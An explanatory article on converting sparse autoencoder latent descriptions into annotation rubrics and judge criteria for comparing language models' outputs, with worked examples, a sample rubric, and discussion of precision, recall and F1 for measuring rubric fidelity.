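# Turning sparse autoencoder latent descriptions into annotation rubrics for grading new model outputs

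## What is a latent description, and why does it need to become a rubric?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a long list of numbers, nearly all zero. Each entry in the list is a latent, and many latents respond to something a person can name, such as mentions of dogs or a reply stuck repeating itself. A latent description is a short phrase, usually written by another language model, that states what the latent seems to respond to. Researchers built SAEs to study what happens inside models, but some now use them to analyze text and find out how one chatbot's replies differ from another's.

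A rubric is a written criterion, with rules for doubtful cases, that an annotator uses to decide whether a text has some property. The annotator may be a person or a language model, which is then usually called a judge. "Mentions of dogs" could be either a description or a rubric. It is correct as a description if the latent responds only to dogs. An annotator using it as a rubric doesn't have the latent to refer to, so the rubric must specify whether a reply about wolves or hot dogs counts.

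### What the SAE computes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds a vector of numbers for every token. Call one such vector $x$. The SAE computes

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_{\text{enc}}$ a list of learned offsets, and $\sigma$ a function that, in the simplest case, replaces negative values with zero. The entries of $a$ are the latents. A second step tries to rebuild the original vector, $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$, and training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$.

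If the network were trained only to reconstruct its input, it could spread the information over every entry of $a$, and no single entry would mean much. A sparse autoencoder therefore also pushes most entries to zero. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to do this. One adds a penalty on the size of the latents to the reconstruction error, so that training minimises $\lVert\hat{x}-x\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$. The other keeps the $K$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero. The hope is that each text involves only a few of the many concepts in a corpus, and that a network limited to a few latents at a time will therefore tend to give each concept its own latent.

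For example, suppose a model's vectors have two numbers, its SAE has three latents, and a token has $x = (2, 0.5)$. The first latent has weights $(1, 0)$ and offset $-1$, which gives $2 - 1 = 1$. The second has weights $(0, 1)$ and offset $-1$, which gives $-0.5$, and $\sigma$ turns that into 0. The third has weights $(-1, 1)$ and no offset, which gives $-1.5$, and $\sigma$ turns that into 0 too. The list for this token is $(1, 0, 0)$. Real lists are much longer. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses an SAE that the company Goodfire trained on layer 50 of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. It has 65,536 latents, and 61,521 of them came with a description.

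### From many tokens to one yes or no

A reply of 400 tokens yields 400 lists of latent values, but to make a claim about replies, we need one answer per reply. For each latent, Jiang and colleagues take the highest value it reaches on any token of the text (max-pooling) and turn that into a yes or no. The latent fires on the text if this maximum exceeds a threshold, often zero. Suppose a dog latent has the values 0, 3.1, 0.4, 0 and 0 on the five words of "The dog chased a ball". The maximum is 3.1, so with a threshold of zero the latent fires. If its value is 0 on every word of "The cat slept", it does not fire on that text.

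These choices affect which texts a latent marks. With the maximum and a threshold of zero, one stray token in two thousand is enough to mark a whole reply, so a latent for dogs may mark a text that no reader would connect with dogs. The rule can also vary within a single paper. In the main text of their paper, Jiang and colleagues count the documents with more than one activated token, but in the appendix they count those with at least one. For a latent that typically fires at a single spot, such as the sign-off of a reply, the two rules could give quite different frequencies.

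*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method that looks for concepts that predict an outcome, such as which headlines attract clicks. It doesn't need pooling because it trains the SAE on text embeddings. The embedding model has already compressed each text into one vector (1,536 numbers in the paper's experiments), so each text gets a single list of latent activations. The SAEs are also small, with around a thousand latents, because each only has to cover one dataset rather than all of language.

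The model whose activations the SAE decomposes is the reader model, and it need not have written the text. A language model computes activations for any text it is given, so Llama can read a reply by Grok-4, xAI's chatbot model, and a latent for dogs should fire if the reply mentions dogs. Using one reader model for two models' outputs allows both to be measured in the same way, without access to the weights of the models being compared. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared methods for finding behavioural differences between models, and included only methods that need no more than API access because those also work on closed models from rival laboratories. When a latent fires on Grok-4's reply, it is evidence about the text and how Llama reads it, but not about what happened inside Grok-4.

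### Where the description comes from

An SAE learns its latents without labels, so someone has to infer what each one represents from its behavior. Jiang and colleagues give a language model ten random texts on which a latent fires and ten on which it does not, and ask for a label that describes what the firing texts have in common. For the latents that matter most to a comparison, they replace the existing label with a new one produced in the same way.

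Movva and colleagues also show the describing model ten texts of each sort, but they contrast texts that activate the latent strongly with texts that activate it weakly, whereas Jiang and colleagues contrast texts that activate it with texts that don't. Movva and colleagues wanted to be sure that some of the examples contained the concept, and they report that several other sampling schemes did about as well. The two methods would probably draw the boundary in different places. For example, a text that mentions a dog in passing might be a positive example under Jiang and colleagues' method and a negative one under Movva and colleagues'. Movva and colleagues also have the model write several candidate descriptions and keep the one that best separates other strongly activating texts from weakly activating ones.

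Either way, a description is based on about twenty texts, ten of them positive examples. If those ten happen to share an incidental topic or format, the description is likely to include it.

Language models were used to describe neurons before they were used to describe SAE latents. In May 2023, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to describe individual neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL from texts that activated them strongly. OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons but acknowledged that GPT-4 still explained neurons less well than humans did. The descriptions scored poorly, with only about 1,000 reaching 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025). Part of the reason is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated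 things, so no one phrase fits it. SAEs were meant to find units that are easier to describe, and later in 2023 *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al., 2023) reported that SAE latents scored better under automated description than the units found by comparable methods. In early 2025, HypotheSAEs turned descriptions into hypotheses about data, and that December Jiang and colleagues applied a similar idea to the outputs of frontier models. In February 2026, Kempf and colleagues tested an SAE-based method directly against one that uses no SAE.

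### From a latent to a graded claim

The comparison of Grok-4 with nine other frontier models by Jiang and colleagues shows how a latent becomes a claim about behaviour. They sampled 1,000 chat prompts, collected every model's replies and passed them all through the reader model. Then:

1. They computed how often each latent fired on each model's replies, and subtracted the highest frequency among the nine others from Grok-4's. They kept at most 200 latents, those with the largest differences above 3 percentage points.
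2. A language model wrote new descriptions for these latents and merged the overlapping ones into no more than ten hypotheses about behaviour.
3. Each hypothesis took the form of a statement about a single reply. One of them begins: "This response explicitly requests more context or details to clarify the user's intent". It mentions neither the model nor the latent.
4. A judge read every reply and answered yes or no for each statement, without seeing any activations.
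5. The share of "yes" answers for Grok-4 minus the share for the runner-up gave the frequency difference. For the request for more context it was 45.6 percentage points over GPT-5.

The hypothesis would have failed if the last number had been near zero, no matter how large the difference in firing was. Jiang and colleagues set the threshold at 1 percentage point.

One weakness of this version is that the judge graded the same replies the latents came from. Some of the largest differences found among 65,536 latents will be due to chance, and grading the same replies cannot reveal which ones. A test is more convincing when it uses held-out outputs, which played no part in finding the latent or writing the rubric. Kempf and colleagues, for example, generated their hypotheses from 1,000 prompts and tested them on 500 others.

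### Why the latent's own count is not enough

The first step already measures how often a latent fires. If it fires on 40% of one model's replies and 10% of another's, the difference in firing rate is real. But people will report that difference using the latent's description, which can be a poor match for what the latent fires on.

*SAEExplainer* (2026), a paper on training a model to write better descriptions, gives two good examples of inaccurate descriptions. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, described one latent as concerning web development instructions, but texts written to fit that description did not activate it at all. The better description concerned the programming language Dart and some of its specific objects. Another latent was labelled "third-person singular verbs", but it activated on the word "Hates" in film titles. Anyone who trusted that label and found the latent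 firing more on model A's outputs would have reported a difference in grammar. These cases were chosen to show the paper's method at its best, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL by checking whether each neuron activated on all the texts that refer to the described concept and on no others. Even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates. Latents are supposed to be easier to describe than neurons, so these rates may not apply to them. But a latent must meet the same standard before a count of its firings can stand in for a count of the concept.

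A latent may also fail to activate on text that fits its description. In the experiments in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), adding an adjective to a noun could switch off many of the latents that were active for the noun alone. An annotator would mark a text about a brown dog as being about a dog, but a latent that is active for "dog" may not activate on it. Jiang and colleagues themselves warn, citing earlier work, that descriptions can generalise poorly to texts outside the examples that produced them.

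The other reason is that a rubric lets more people check the claim. Latent 30037 in the Goodfire SAE, for example, has the description "model is stuck in repetitive output loop". A developer who learns that this latent fires more often on its new model can't check this without Llama, the same SAE and the same threshold. With a rubric for what counts as a repetitive loop, anyone who has the outputs can count the loops and dispute the result if their count differs.

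### Finding concepts and acting on them

Peng and colleagues extend this division of labour into a general argument about what SAEs are for. SAEs had a run of bad results in 2025. In one evaluation, covering 113 classification tasks, a classifier that used latents did no better than one that used the model's own activations. In another, with 500 concepts, four simpler methods beat the SAE at detecting whether a text contained a given concept, and plain prompting beat it at making a model express one. Peng and colleagues accept these findings but point out that in every such task the researcher names the concept beforehand. This puts the SAE at a disadvantage, because its reconstruction cannot carry more information about a token than the vector it reconstructs. They argue that SAEs do well when the researcher is trying to find the concept, such as which features of a headline predict clicks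 or how one model's replies differ from another's. The concept itself need not be new to the researcher, who may understand surprise but not know that it predicts clicks.

For rubrics, the most important point Peng and colleagues make is that an unreliable latent can still suggest a hypothesis worth testing. Suppose a latent for surprise misses half of the surprising headlines. It is useless as a detector, but it can still give someone the idea that surprise predicts clicks. Annotators can then mark every headline for surprise directly, and at that point, they write, "the activations are no longer needed". If surprise does not predict clicks, the annotations will show it.

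This is a good argument for checking latents with rubrics, but a weaker one for using SAEs. The two lead authors also led the work on HypotheSAEs, which supplies one of their two main examples of success. They acknowledge that other researchers may think the important problems involve known concepts, or may find the dividing line too neat. Results from Kempf and colleagues also somewhat weaken the case for SAEs. Finding unforeseen differences between models is a discovery task, and a pipeline of ordinary language-model calls did about as well on it overall as the SAE, though its hypotheses tended to be more abstract. Annotation can expose a latent's misleading description, but it can't recover a difference that no latent picked up. A hypothesis still needs a rubric, whether or not it came from an SAE.

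### Precision, recall and F1

A rubric's fidelity is how closely annotations made with it match the latent's firing on the same texts. Measuring it starts with four counts. Suppose a latent fires on 100 of 1,000 outputs, and an annotator using the rubric marks 120 of the 1,000 "yes", including 80 on which the latent fired. Then there are 80 outputs with both a "yes" and a firing, 40 with only a "yes", 20 with only a firing, and 860 with neither.

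| | Latent fires | Latent silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotator: yes** | 80 (true positives, TP) | 40 (false positives, FP) | 120 |
| **Annotator: no** | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 860 (true negatives, TN) | 880 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the annotator's "yes" texts on which the latent fires, TP / (TP + FP), here 80/120 or 0.67. Recall is the share of the latent's texts that the annotator marks "yes", TP / (TP + FN), here 80/100 or 0.80. A rubric with low precision is too broad: it lets in many texts on which the latent is silent. One with low recall is too narrow. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

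$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

which comes to 160/220, or 0.73. The 860 outputs on which both sides stay quiet do not enter into it, and for rare latents that is just as well. An annotator who answered "no" to everything would agree with this latent on 900 outputs out of 1,000 and would have found nothing. What F1 cannot do is tell a broad rubric from a narrow one: swap the 40 and the 20 in the table and it stays the same.

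"True" and "false" in the table mean only agreement and disagreement with the latent, so a false positive may be a reply that is full of dogs but on which the latent didn't fire. Movva and colleagues also use the latent as the reference. When Jiang and colleagues test the quality of latents in an appendix, they treat the judge's answers as the truth and the latent's firings as the predictions. This swaps precision and recall but doesn't change F1, so F1 has the same definition in both papers, while precision in one is recall in the other.

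## How is a description rewritten as a criterion for new text?

Jiang and colleagues published the prompts they used to turn a latent's description into a question for a judge. They describe the latent again from the texts under study, rewrite the description as a statement about a whole reply, merge overlapping statements, and give the judge rules for doubtful cases. A language model, usually Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, does the describing, merging and judging. Small differences in the researchers' instructions to the model change which replies meet the criterion.

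### Describing the latent again

Goodfire's descriptions came from chat conversations and may not fit the same latents on other text, such as solutions to coding problems, so Jiang and colleagues replace some of them. They give the describing model the ten firing and ten non-firing documents, with double angle brackets around every token where the activation is above zero. They ask it for the most specific and concise property that the firing documents share and the others lack, preferably a single property rather than a list.

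The brackets show where the latent fired, which may not be where the concept is. When the reader model reaches a token, it has already processed everything before it, so a latent for apologies might fire only on the comma after "I'm sorry". Jiang and colleagues therefore tell the describing model several times to read the words before the brackets as well. They also tell it to ignore firings on the end-of-text marker, which is a technical symbol rather than part of the writing.

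A latent's old description can be badly wrong in a new setting. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier write-up of the same project, gives an example. The team had a model rewrite chat replies in thirteen tones, then looked for latents that fired more often on each rewritten set. For the "organized" tone, which lays a reply out as questions and answers, the third-ranked latent had the description "Qt framework and Q-prefixed technology terms" (Qt is a programming toolkit). The latent was probably responding to the letter Q in front of each question, and a judge looking for mentions of Qt would have found nothing.

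New examples can differ in ways unrelated to the latent. When Jiang and colleagues studied how OpenAI's models changed from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, they took the twenty replies where the latent fired from GPT-5 and the twenty where it did not from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Any other difference between the models would therefore also appear between the two sets. If GPT-5's replies are also longer or more heavily formatted, for example, the description may include length or formatting even though neither has anything to do with the latent. Drawing both sets from the same model would avoid this.

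### Making it a statement about a whole reply

One description from the Goodfire SAE is "Question and answer transition points in educational content". It refers to places in a text, but an annotator has to give one answer for the whole text, so the description has to be rewritten as something like "This response is laid out as a series of questions and answers".

Jiang and colleagues begin this conversion when they describe the latent. Besides a short label, they ask for one sentence of the form "This document contains X". When they later merge latents, they ask for one or two sentences that begin "This response" and let someone identify the property without further help. The sentences must not name the models and must be specific enough to exclude replies without the property. The judge is given one reply at a time, so it cannot assess a comparison such as "more cautious than GPT-5". If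 the sentences named Grok-4, the judge might also use outside information about Grok-4.

The instructions don't always work. One of the paper's baselines, which uses no SAE, clusters differences a language model noticed between pairs of replies. One resulting hypothesis is that the response either gives a more complete answer or is "significantly less helpful and more incomplete than other models". Nobody can check that against a single reply, and almost any reply would satisfy one half of it. The judge still returned answers, which produced a difference of 1.5 percentage points, enough to pass the paper's threshold for a valid hypothesis.

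Latents for punctuation and common words cause a different problem. Jiang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to coding problems with and without a system prompt telling it that it was being evaluated. One hypothesis was that the response uses certain punctuation marks, including periods and commas, at the end of a sentence, phrase or block of code, "within explanatory or algorithmic text". Taken literally, this describes nearly every written explanation. Yet the judge found the property 15.5 points more often with the evaluation prompt, so it must have answered "no" for at least 15.5% of the replies without that prompt. Perhaps those replies were mostly bare code. If so, the judge was measuring whether the model explained its code, which is a more interesting finding than a difference in punctuation.

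If a statement applies to the whole reply, the rubric also needs to specify whether one instance is enough, or each annotator will have to guess. A latent can fire because of a single token, and a single table is likewise enough to make "This response contains a table" true. But a latent for formal tone may fire on one stiff sentence in a casual reply, and an annotator could reasonably answer no to "This response has a formal tone."

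### Merging latents

To merge up to 200 latents into at most ten hypotheses, Jiang and colleagues show a model each latent's new description, the difference in its firing frequency, one document on which it fires and one on which it doesn't. They also ask the model, "What are the most significant, interesting differences?" Merging therefore involves some selection, since the model can leave out differences it doesn't rate as interesting.

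It can also leave out latents with bad descriptions. In the earlier write-up, the team removed low-scoring latents before summarising the rest. In the paper's merging prompt, the model has to disregard any latent whose description doesn't fit the bracketed tokens, which it judges from a single pair of documents.

Merging makes the results readable, but a merged rubric no longer corresponds to any one latent. Each hypothesis lists the IDs of the latents behind it, so the rubric can still be traced to them. But if a rubric combines five latents, it is unclear which latent's firings the annotations should match. One could compare the annotations with the texts on which any of the five fires, but that combination is a new detector that nobody has described or checked.

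The combined frequency of merged latents can't be calculated from their individual frequencies alone either. Suppose two latents each fire on 30% of model A's replies and 10% of model B's. At least one of them fires on between 30% and 60% of A's replies and between 10% and 20% of B's, depending on how often both fire on the same reply. The combined difference between the models could therefore be anything from 10 to 50 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues have the merging model report the largest individual difference, which here is 20 points. This doesn't affect the final result, because the judge recounts from scratch, but it poorly predicts what the judge will find.

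Merging can also leave overlapping hypotheses. Grok-4's largest difference, at 46.3 points, was an open offer of further help, and its second largest was a request for more context. Jiang and colleagues quote a Grok-4 reply to a riddle that ends "give me more context or clarification and I'll reassess!", which arguably satisfies both. The instructions called for clearly distinct hypotheses, but these two may largely describe the same habit.

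*What Limits Us?* (2026), which sorts the limitations that language-technology papers report about themselves, merges categories more conservatively. When a proposed category is a synonym or a special case of an existing one, a language model recommends merging the two and listing the proposed category as a bullet under "Includes" at the end of the existing definition. Latent descriptions could be merged the same way. If the merged rubric lists what each latent contributed, an annotator can note which item a reply satisfied, and a researcher can still compare that item with the latent it came from.

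### Rules for doubtful cases

The judge that checks differences between models gets the statement, one reply and a short list of rules. It should look for explicit and implicit signs of the property. If it is unsure, it must answer "NO". If the reply comes close without qualifying, the judge must describe an altered version that would have qualified. It writes three to five sentences of reasoning before answering.

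The rule about near misses is useful because the judge has to identify what is missing. A researcher can agree or disagree with a reason such as "The reply would have qualified if it had asked a question", but a bare "NO" gives no reason to assess. The rule about implicit signs is in tension with the rule about uncertainty, because the first encourages a generous reading and the second a strict one. The prompt doesn't specify which rule takes priority when a sign is implicit and therefore uncertain.

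Jiang and colleagues use a much looser rule for a different task, finding concepts that tend to occur in the same text. Their judge counts a feature as present if the text has the property "or is related to the feature's concept". It checks a list of descriptions at once and returns only ones and zeros. For example, the criterion might be that a response includes a disclaimer about the subjectivity of its information, and a reply might begin "People disagree about the best pizza in Naples". This isn't quite a disclaimer, so a judge that must answer "NO" when unsure would probably reject it, but the looser rule would accept it because it is clearly related to subjectivity.

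The rules differ because Jiang and colleagues want to find correlations between concepts, and they note that a concept may be broader than any single latent. But the two rules would give different frequencies for the same criterion on the same replies, so a figure such as "20% of replies contain a disclaimer" is hard to interpret without the decision rule.

Movva and colleagues also have their annotator answer no when uncertain, and they add seven worked examples on unrelated properties. In one, a reviewer hates a paper's logic but praises its prose, and the text still counts as appreciating the writing style. In another, the property is "is better than group B", and the right answer is no because it's unclear what the property means. This default is sensible, but it means that an unintelligible rubric produces a column of "no" answers, just as a property that never occurs would. The short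 explanation given with each answer distinguishes the two cases.

### Writing several descriptions and keeping the best

Movva and colleagues skip the conversion from tokens to documents because their SAE gives each text one value per latent. Their descriptions start as verb phrases about a text, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked". They ask for concrete attributes and explain how specific to be. For example, if all the positive texts mention golden or Labrador retrievers, the right description is "mentions retriever dogs", not "mentions dogs" or "mentions Golden retrievers".

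By default, the positive texts come from the top tenth of the texts that activate the latent, and the negative texts come from the bottom tenth. The describing model's prompt labels the negative texts as ones that "do not activate the neuron", although they all activate it weakly. So the model has to find a concept present in one group and absent from the other, when the groups may differ only in degree. The choice of examples also affects how broad the description is.

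GPT-4o writes three candidate descriptions for each latent, each from a different random draw of texts. GPT-4o-mini then uses each candidate to mark 100 strongly activating and 100 weakly activating texts, and the candidate with the highest F1 wins. Movva and colleagues tested variations of this procedure on 100 latents from restaurant reviews:

| Change to the procedure | Effect on mean F1 |
|---|---|
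| One candidate instead of three | −0.04 |
| Five candidates instead of three | +0.01 |
| Ten example texts instead of twenty | −0.03 |
| Fifty example texts instead of twenty | no effect |
| One sorted list with activation values instead of two separate groups | −0.06 |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | −0.03, not significant |

These averages don't show how much the result for a single latent depends on luck. In another test, the researchers wrote ten candidates for each of 20 latents. The median F1 was 0.79 for the best candidate and 0.53 for the worst, although the latent, the model and the instructions were the same. Used together as hypotheses, the best candidates explained 76% of the variation in star ratings on new reviews, while the worst explained 61%.

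Comparing the best of ten descriptions with the worst is an extreme comparison, since most single descriptions will fall somewhere in between. On congressional speeches, Movva and colleagues also used the first description without checking it. This gave 14 significant hypotheses out of 20, compared with 15 when they checked, with the same overall predictive accuracy, and it reduced the cost from $1.29 to $0.15. The check is close to optional for a study that reports twenty hypotheses together. It matters more when a conclusion depends on one latent, because a single bad description could invalidate that conclusion, and at these prices there is little reason to skip it.

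### What codebooks add

Social scientists had the same difficulty with human readers long before language models. In content analysis, people called coders read texts and count categories defined in a written codebook. *How (Not) To Write a Software Engineering Abstract* (2025), a content analysis of research abstracts, developed its codebook both before and during the counting. Its training phase was meant to give the coders a shared understanding of the rules, but it also heavily shaped the early codebook, presumably because people find gaps in a rule when they try to apply it.

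A criterion such as "This response includes a disclaimer" is only the first line of a codebook entry. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026), which has language models write and apply codebooks, requires a label, a definition, an inclusion rule, an exclusion rule and an example for every code. It considers a code defective if it is so broad that it would cover most of the texts. The model applying the codebook must use each code exactly as defined and may not invent or rename any.

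Latent descriptions most obviously lack an exclusion rule. The describing model sees texts that don't activate the latent, but it describes only what the activating texts have in common. Words like "often" don't supply an exclusion rule. In the Grok-4 criterion about offering further help, the offer is "often" a concluding line and "may" follow a refusal. An offer in the middle of a reply also meets this criterion, so neither phrase helps an annotator decide whether a reply qualifies.

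Borderline examples help more. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreement between language models to find the ambiguous entries in a codebook, which experts then settle. Each entry has separate fields for clear examples, cases that only just qualify, cases that come close but fail, and clear non-examples. A language model rewrites the entries. To keep it from inventing its own boundaries, every new example must come from a passage the annotators disagreed on, and every new rule must come from an expert's answer.

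Nobody knows in advance whether a latent described as "dogs" also covers wolves. The rubric's author has to decide, based either on how the latent behaves on borderline texts or on what the researcher wants to measure. These can conflict, so the author should state in the rubric which one they used.

*How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026) recommends avoiding circular or repetitive definitions and using several distinct descriptions that share few words. For example, the circular definition "Sarcasm: the response is sarcastic" could be replaced with "The response states the opposite of what it means in order to mock", which gives an annotator something specific to check, even if it has its own idea of sarcasm.

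Researchers also test a codebook's rules before the main count. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of posts by people who wanted OpenAI to keep GPT-4o, refined its definitions and boundary rules after several rounds of pilot coding. After the full count, the researchers rechecked the categories most prone to missed cases or unclear boundaries, without changing the scheme. They had first screened out posts with too little content to code. Model outputs need a similar screen, because a refusal or an empty reply provides little evidence about style.

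Language models can also run the pilot, but their approval alone is weak evidence that the codebook works. In *SCALE* (2025), language-model agents apply a codebook, discuss their disagreements and decide whether to revise it. In one exchange about Facebook posts by breast cancer organisations, an agent found no need for changes because every rule had been used at least once and the rules hardly overlapped. But coders can misapply a rule every time they use it. The second agent began its verdict with the same sentence as the first, so its agreement adds little evidence.

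### Yes or no, or a scale?

A latent's activation is a number, so grading a property on a scale such as 0 to 3 may seem more natural than a yes/no answer. The codebook format in *Who Writes the Codebook?* allows ordered levels as well as plain categories. Yes/no answers lose information. On restaurant reviews, the share of variation in ratings that Movva and colleagues could explain fell by 6 percentage points when they replaced the activations of their top 20 latents with annotations. They suggest that yes/no answers may be too coarse, but also mention imperfect descriptions and careless annotation as possible causes.

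Every boundary between levels on a scale needs a rule, so a four-point scale gives annotators three places to disagree, compared with one for a yes/no question. A high activation also may not mean that the text contains more of the property. For example, a latent for dogs could activate more strongly on one clear mention of a "Labrador" than on a page of vague references to pets.

For comparing two models, a yes-or-no question is usually better than a scale, because the frequency difference compares the share of each model's outputs that get a "yes". If the amount matters, the question can include it, for example by requiring at least two instances. A researcher who uses a scale should set the cut-off between "no" and "yes" before looking at the results, since a cut-off chosen afterwards could enlarge the difference.

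### A worked case: personified objects

In their study of OpenAI's models, Jiang and colleagues looked for pairs of latents, one firing on prompts and the other on replies, whose association grew stronger with each new model. They found about 70 pairs and chose one "largely out of interest". Its prompt latent concerned staying in character during role-play, and its reply latent was described as "poetic descriptions of dynamic natural phenomena".

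When Jiang and colleagues described the reply latent again, they no longer mentioned nature. In the new description, the response personifies inanimate settings and objects, using "sensory, present-tense predicates that give them agency". The objects project light, sound or motion, which creates atmosphere and moves the story along. Because this description came from a single latent with no merging, its fidelity is still measurable. They then tested the description on new role-play prompts.

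Four invented sentences show how far apart the descriptions are:

| Sentence | Poetic description of a natural phenomenon? | Personifies an object or setting? |
|---|---|---|
| Waves of green light ripple across the winter sky. | Yes | No |
| The storm sulks behind the hills, waiting for me to leave. | Yes | Yes |
| The old radiator grumbles at me all night, jealous of the fire. | No | Yes |
| Neon hums above the empty bar. | No | Unclear |

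The neon sign is a problem because neon signs literally hum. The sound comes from an inanimate object and adds atmosphere, so it fits much of the new description, but nothing about it is human. A judge that must answer no when unsure would probably reject the sentence, while one that accepts anything related to the concept would probably accept it.

The new description has two other problems. An annotator who takes "present-tense" literally would reject "The radiator grumbled at me". The describing model may have included the tense because role-play replies are often in the present tense, or because the latent responds to it. Testing the latent on the same passages in both tenses would show whether it does. The clause about moving the story along is a worse problem because it describes the purpose of the personification, which annotators will rarely agree on.

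Whether the rubric should keep the restriction on tense depends on its purpose. A rubric meant to reproduce the latent's firings should keep it until a test shows that it is unnecessary. If the purpose is to find out whether newer models personify objects more often, the rubric should drop the restriction, because an object described in the past tense is no less personified. The rubric below omits the restriction. It is the author's illustration and does not come from any published study.

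| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the reply personify at least one inanimate object or setting? |
| Definition | The reply gives something that is not alive a feeling, a wish, a thought, speech or a deliberate act. |
| Include | Objects, buildings, weather and landscapes, in any tense. One clear instance is enough. Comparisons count if they attribute a human state ("the house sighed as if it were tired"). |
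| Exclude | Literal light, sound or movement. Set phrases such as "time flies" or "the data suggest". People, animals, plants, robots and software. Objects that are living characters in the story, such as a talking teapot. The speaker itself, if the prompt asked the model to play an object. |
| Clear yes | "The old radiator grumbles at me all night, jealous of the fire." |
| Only just yes | "The staircase complains under my boots." |
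| Close, but no | "Neon hums above the empty bar." |
| Clear no | "Waves of green light ripple across the winter sky." |
| If unsure | Answer no, and quote the phrase that came closest. |
| Not gradable | Set aside refusals and empty replies, and report their number for each model. |

Some of these rulings are debatable. The staircase could easily be ruled the other way, because "complain" is a common word for creaking. An annotator must read the prompt to apply the exclusion for a speaker that is itself an object, but the standard judge prompt of Jiang and colleagues includes only the reply. Without this exclusion, though, a model asked to play a lighthouse would get a "yes" merely for following instructions.

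A pilot would show which rulings lead to disagreement. Two annotators could mark fifty replies separately, compare their answers and add a rule or an example wherever they disagreed. They would then finalize the wording and grade fresh replies, because the fifty pilot replies no longer count as held-out outputs.

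## How is agreement between annotators and the latent measured?

Fidelity is simple to compute from the latent's firings and the annotator's answers on the same texts. Choosing the texts is harder, and the choice can change the score so much that an F1 of 0.8 means little unless the reader knows which texts it came from.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, a paper on training SAEs with less redundant latents, run a small version of the test:

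1. They record where each of 128 latents activates in two million tokens of text.
2. A language model reads 15 short passages that activate the latent and describes it in at most 30 words.
3. A second language model, GPT-5-mini, gets the description and 15 new passages in random order, without activations, and lists the ones on which it expects the latent to fire.
4. The share of correct predictions is the latent's score.

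One of their descriptions concerns words for round or circular shapes. The new passages include one about a "circular polished silver bezel", one about a buried crater, and one that mentions the eleventh round of a competition. A judge who follows the description should reject the last one, but the latent may respond to the word "round" in any sense, and the test would then count the rejection as an error.

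To test a rubric instead of a description, a researcher would give the judge the full rubric and whole replies. The researcher should also ask the judge whether the property is present, because annotators grading new outputs have to decide that. Jin and colleagues instead tell the judge that it is predicting a neuron's response. Since neurons often respond to single words, the judge might accept "the eleventh round" even though it doesn't fit the plain meaning of the description.

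### When does the latent count as firing?

Suppose a dog latent activates strongly on 60 texts about dogs and weakly on 40 texts that mention a dog in passing. An annotator says yes to all 60 and to 30 of the 40. With a firing threshold of zero, precision is 1.00 and recall is 0.90, so the rubric looks slightly narrow. If the threshold excludes the weak activations, precision is 0.67 and recall is 1.00, so the rubric looks too broad. Raising the threshold lowers F1 from 0.95 to 0.80 even though the rubric and the annotator's answers stay the same.

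Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, a set of four tests for descriptions, avoid choosing a threshold. They have a language model rate each text for the described concept, take those ratings as the truth, and sort the texts by activation. They then compute the average precision,

$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of texts above threshold $j$ that contain the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of all concept texts that lie above it. If the five texts with the highest activations are rated yes, yes, no, yes and no, and there are no other concept texts, the average precision is $(1 + 1 + 0.75)/3$, or 0.92.

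This is a good summary of a latent over its whole range. But a claim that one model's replies trigger the latent more often than another's depends on a single threshold, so the fidelity test should use that same threshold.

Puri and colleagues' judge rates each text 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly expressed and 2 if it is clearly expressed, and they discard the 1s before scoring. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes latents in a structured language instead of ordinary prose, does the same. When Puri and colleagues compared judges, GPT-4o gave 24,766 ratings of 1 and 19,716 ratings of 2, so discarding the 1s would drop more than half of the texts it rated as expressing the concept at least partly. The 1s are also the hard cases. GPT-4o mini matched 93% of GPT-4o's 0s and 79% of its 2s, but only 45% of its 1s, so discarding them probably raises the score. Someone counting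 how many replies contain a disclaimer can't discard them, because every reply has to be classified as containing one or not.

### Strong activations or the whole range?

The positives are texts on which the latent fires, and a researcher can sample them from the top of its activation range or from the whole range. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, take 100 activating passages per latent, ten from each tenth of its activation distribution, and 100 passages on which it does not fire. Each tenth contains the same number of activating passages, so the sample is close to what the latent ordinarily fires on. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses the same design with 50 passages of each kind.

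Movva and colleagues take their positive examples only from the top tenth of activations, so a narrow rubric can score very well. If a dog latent activates most strongly on golden retrievers, the rubric "mentions a golden retriever" might have perfect recall in the top tenth but miss nearly every text that activates the latent less strongly.

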